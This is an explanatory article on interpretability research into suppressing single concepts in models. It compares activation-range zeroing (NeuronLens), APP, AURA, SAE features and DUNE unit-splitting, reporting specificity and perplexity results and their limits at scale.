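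Using ranges instead of zeroing whole coordinates made almost no difference for film reviews, the pair of classes with the striking overlap. In Llama, ranges reduced the damage to the other class by about one point. In GPT-2, zeroing whole coordinates lowered accuracy on one class by 94 points and raised it on the other by 5. With only two labels, a model that stops predicting one label predicts the other more often, so accuracy on the other class can't show side damage.

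Zeroing ranges affected general ability less than zeroing whole coordinates. It raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 or 13 for whole coordinates. The ranges come from the token where the model is about to name a class, and ordinary text may rarely produce activations within them. If so, perplexity would stay low even if the ranges for two classes overlapped completely.

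Llama normally scored 53% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It scored 51% to 53% with whole coordinates zeroed and 53% to 54% with ranges zeroed. These differences are too small to mean much. The detailed scores change in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests the test had only 200 questions.

Shrinking Llama's coordinates instead of zeroing them reduced the damage to other encyclopaedia categories more than using ranges did. Without ranges, shrinking caused an average side damage of 32 points, although the target also lost less than it did with zeroing (71 points). Shrinking only within the range reduced the side damage to 23 points, and shrinking most strongly near the target's average reduced it to 19.

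Changing a whole direction was sometimes even more specific. For news topics, the researchers calculated the difference between Llama's average vectors for the target topic and for the other topics, then subtracted a multiple of this direction in a middle layer. For two of the four topics, this lowered accuracy on the target by 98 points and on the other topics by only 1 and 3 points. Zeroing ranges lowered accuracy on the other topics by 34 and 39 points in those cases. But subtracting the direction barely affected a third topic, and it raised perplexity slightly more than zeroing ranges did.

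### Why the last layer is a favourable place to test

In GPT-2, zeroing ranges suppressed one concept with little effect on the others only in the last of the 12 layers. In a test on emotions, zeroing ranges in that layer lowered accuracy by an average of 57 points on the target emotion and 4.5 points on the others. In the fifth layer, it lowered accuracy by 50 points on the target and 57 on the others.

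The last layer comes just before the model outputs a label, and fine-tuning trains the model to distinguish these labels. At this layer, the method may therefore remove the model's ability to answer "sport" rather than the concept of sport. A model that had lost the concept should also do worse at continuing a match report, but the experiments did not test this.

The researchers did test some narrower concepts by checking whether Llama could still predict particular pronouns, brackets, punctuation marks and verbs. Zeroing ranges worked better here. For "they", zeroing whole coordinates lowered accuracy by 50 points on "they" and 40 on the other pronouns, while zeroing ranges lowered it by 61 and 9. These are still choices between a handful of next words, but the model had no special training on them, which makes the result more encouraging.

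### Measuring how much the activations overlap

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, developed a score for how well a unit's activations separate concepts. They compared hidden-state coordinates with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Three of the four researchers also worked on NeuronLens, so the study is not independent confirmation.

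Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on concept $i$, and let $M$ be the average of the distributions for all $k$ concepts. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is a scaled version of the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the unit responds identically to every concept, mixing the distributions adds no spread and $D$ is 0. If the distributions never overlap, $D$ is 1.

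As an example of scores between these extremes, suppose a unit is always either low or high. If it is low on 70% of texts about cats and high on 70% of texts about tax law, $D$ is 0.34. If both figures are 90%, $D$ is 0.73.

Gemma's coordinates had average scores between 0.31 and 0.41 on five sets of concepts. With two concepts, that would be like the 70% case, so a typical coordinate gives only weak evidence about which concept is present. This is more consistent with the heavy overlap in Llama than with each concept having its own range.

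SAE features separated the concepts better, with scores of 0.45 to 0.71 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. Part of the increase may come from rare features. A feature scores 1 if it fires for only one concept, so a feature that fires only once in the whole sample always scores 1. Wider and sparser SAEs tend to have more rare features, and they also had the highest scores.

### Whole and partial suppression

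Fereidouni and colleagues then compared several ways of removing a concept. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation $x$ came from the target concept $c$, and shrinks the activation accordingly:

$$x \ \leftarrow\ \left(1 - \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}\right) x$$

Suppose there are only two concepts, and an activation of 3 is four times as common for sport as for business. The fraction is then 0.8, so APP shrinks the activation to 0.6. Like NeuronLens, APP only changes activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's average activation.

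Another method, AURA, scales down all of a unit's activations by the same factor, which depends on how well the unit detects the target. The table gives averages over the five sets of concepts for Gemma and the SAE with the highest scores. Specificity is the accuracy lost on the target minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts, in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity, coordinates | Rise in perplexity, coordinates | Specificity, SAE features | Rise in perplexity, SAE features |
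|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the whole unit | 11 | 18.3 | 28 | 3.8 |
| Zero the range | 11 | 1.3 | 31 | 0.5 |
| AURA | 6 | 2.0 | 44 | 0.4 |
| APP | 16 | 0.3 | 41 | 0.2 |

On Gemma's own coordinates, zeroing the range was no more specific than zeroing the whole unit. In Gemma, NeuronLens therefore kept only the perplexity advantage it had in Llama.

APP was somewhat more specific on these coordinates, largely because its effects were weaker overall. It lowered accuracy by an average of 18 points on the target and 2 points on other concepts, compared with 34 and 23 for zeroing ranges. The formula should have weaker effects when concepts overlap. If 14 concepts have identical distributions, APP shrinks each activation by only a fourteenth, which protects the other concepts but hardly affects the target.

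All four methods were more specific on average with SAE features, and the partial methods improved most. The worst result for whole features was on parts of speech, where zeroing the features for one lowered accuracy on all four parts of speech by 68 points each.

In DeepSeek, SAE features made APP about three times as specific, so it separated the labels better. But they also did more damage to the model's general predictions, raising perplexity by an average of 3.5 instead of 0.1.

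The separation score correlated with specificity, at 0.77 for the partial methods and 0.66 for zeroing whole units. However, coordinates tended to be low on both measures and SAE features high on both, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between these two kinds of unit.

These tests also took place under favourable conditions. The researchers changed activations only immediately before the output, at the token where the model names the label. They also left out SAE features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts, so the results provide little evidence about features for narrow concepts.

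Even when one part of a model separates concepts well, changing one concept there can still affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences for tense, sentiment, subject area and whether the verb was active or passive. Most SAE features in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B predicted only one of these properties, yet steering the best feature for one property often changed several others. Restricting edits to neurons that distinguish a word's meanings, as described earlier, helped only slightly.

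### Separating concepts by their source

Different inputs can produce exactly the same activation for two concepts. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, which are 5 and 1 for dogs and 1 and 5 for violins. The activation is 6 both times, so the concepts can be distinguished by their inputs but not by any range of activation values.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, used this to split units into parts. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a vision transformer, and their units are output coordinates rather than MLP neurons. The method has four steps:

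1. Find the image regions that activate a unit most strongly.
2. For each region, calculate how much every input contributed, which is the input's value times its weight.
3. Group regions with similar patterns of contributions. Each group stands for one concept.
4. Create one sub-unit per group, and divide the original weights among the sub-units. An input that matters mainly for one group goes to that group's sub-unit, and the sub-units share the rest equally.

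The weights of the sub-units add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the original activation and the model behaves exactly as before. Replacing the activations with an SAE's approximations lowered the model's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. The images that most activated each sub-unit were also more alike, with a coherence score of 65, compared with 36 for the original units and 57 for the best SAE.

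Bağcı and colleagues also tried to remove objects from the captions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. To remove a cake, they asked the model whether the image contained one, found the sub-units that most favoured "yes", and pushed their activations below zero. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than when the researchers changed the original units or SAE features. This is a better test than changing a label, because the model has to describe the rest of the scene. However, the method splits each unit separately, so one concept may have sub-units in many places, and suppressing it requires finding enough of them.

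### What hundreds of concepts would require

The tests of activation ranges use sets of 2 to 14 concepts. With hundreds of concepts, it would be much harder to keep the ranges from overlapping. Each range is five standard deviations wide, so if the averages of 100 concepts were spread evenly over 20 standard deviations, the range for a concept in the middle would contain the averages of about 25 others. Different units could separate different pairs of concepts, such as "dog" from "tax law" on one unit and "dog" from "violin" on another. But every edit would still disturb many other concepts a little, so the method would work only if the model still performed well despite these disturbances.

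For NeuronLens to suppress one concept without disturbing the others, concepts would also have to keep their activation ranges when they occur together. Each text in the classification tests has only one correct label, but an article about a football club's finances involves both sport and business. If the contributions add up, as they do in the linear picture of superposition, the coordinate that averages 2 for sport and 5 for business could have an activation of 7. That is outside both ranges, so NeuronLens would fail to suppress sport.

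The ranges would have to hold across different prompts and positions in a text. A range measured just before the model answers "sport" is of little use if the same coordinate behaves differently in the middle of a story about a match.

Finally, researchers would need labeled examples of every concept they wanted to protect. If they have none for chess, and chess produces activations in the range for sport, suppressing sport will also disrupt how the model processes chess. Perplexity on general text probably wouldn't reveal this, because so little of that text is about chess.
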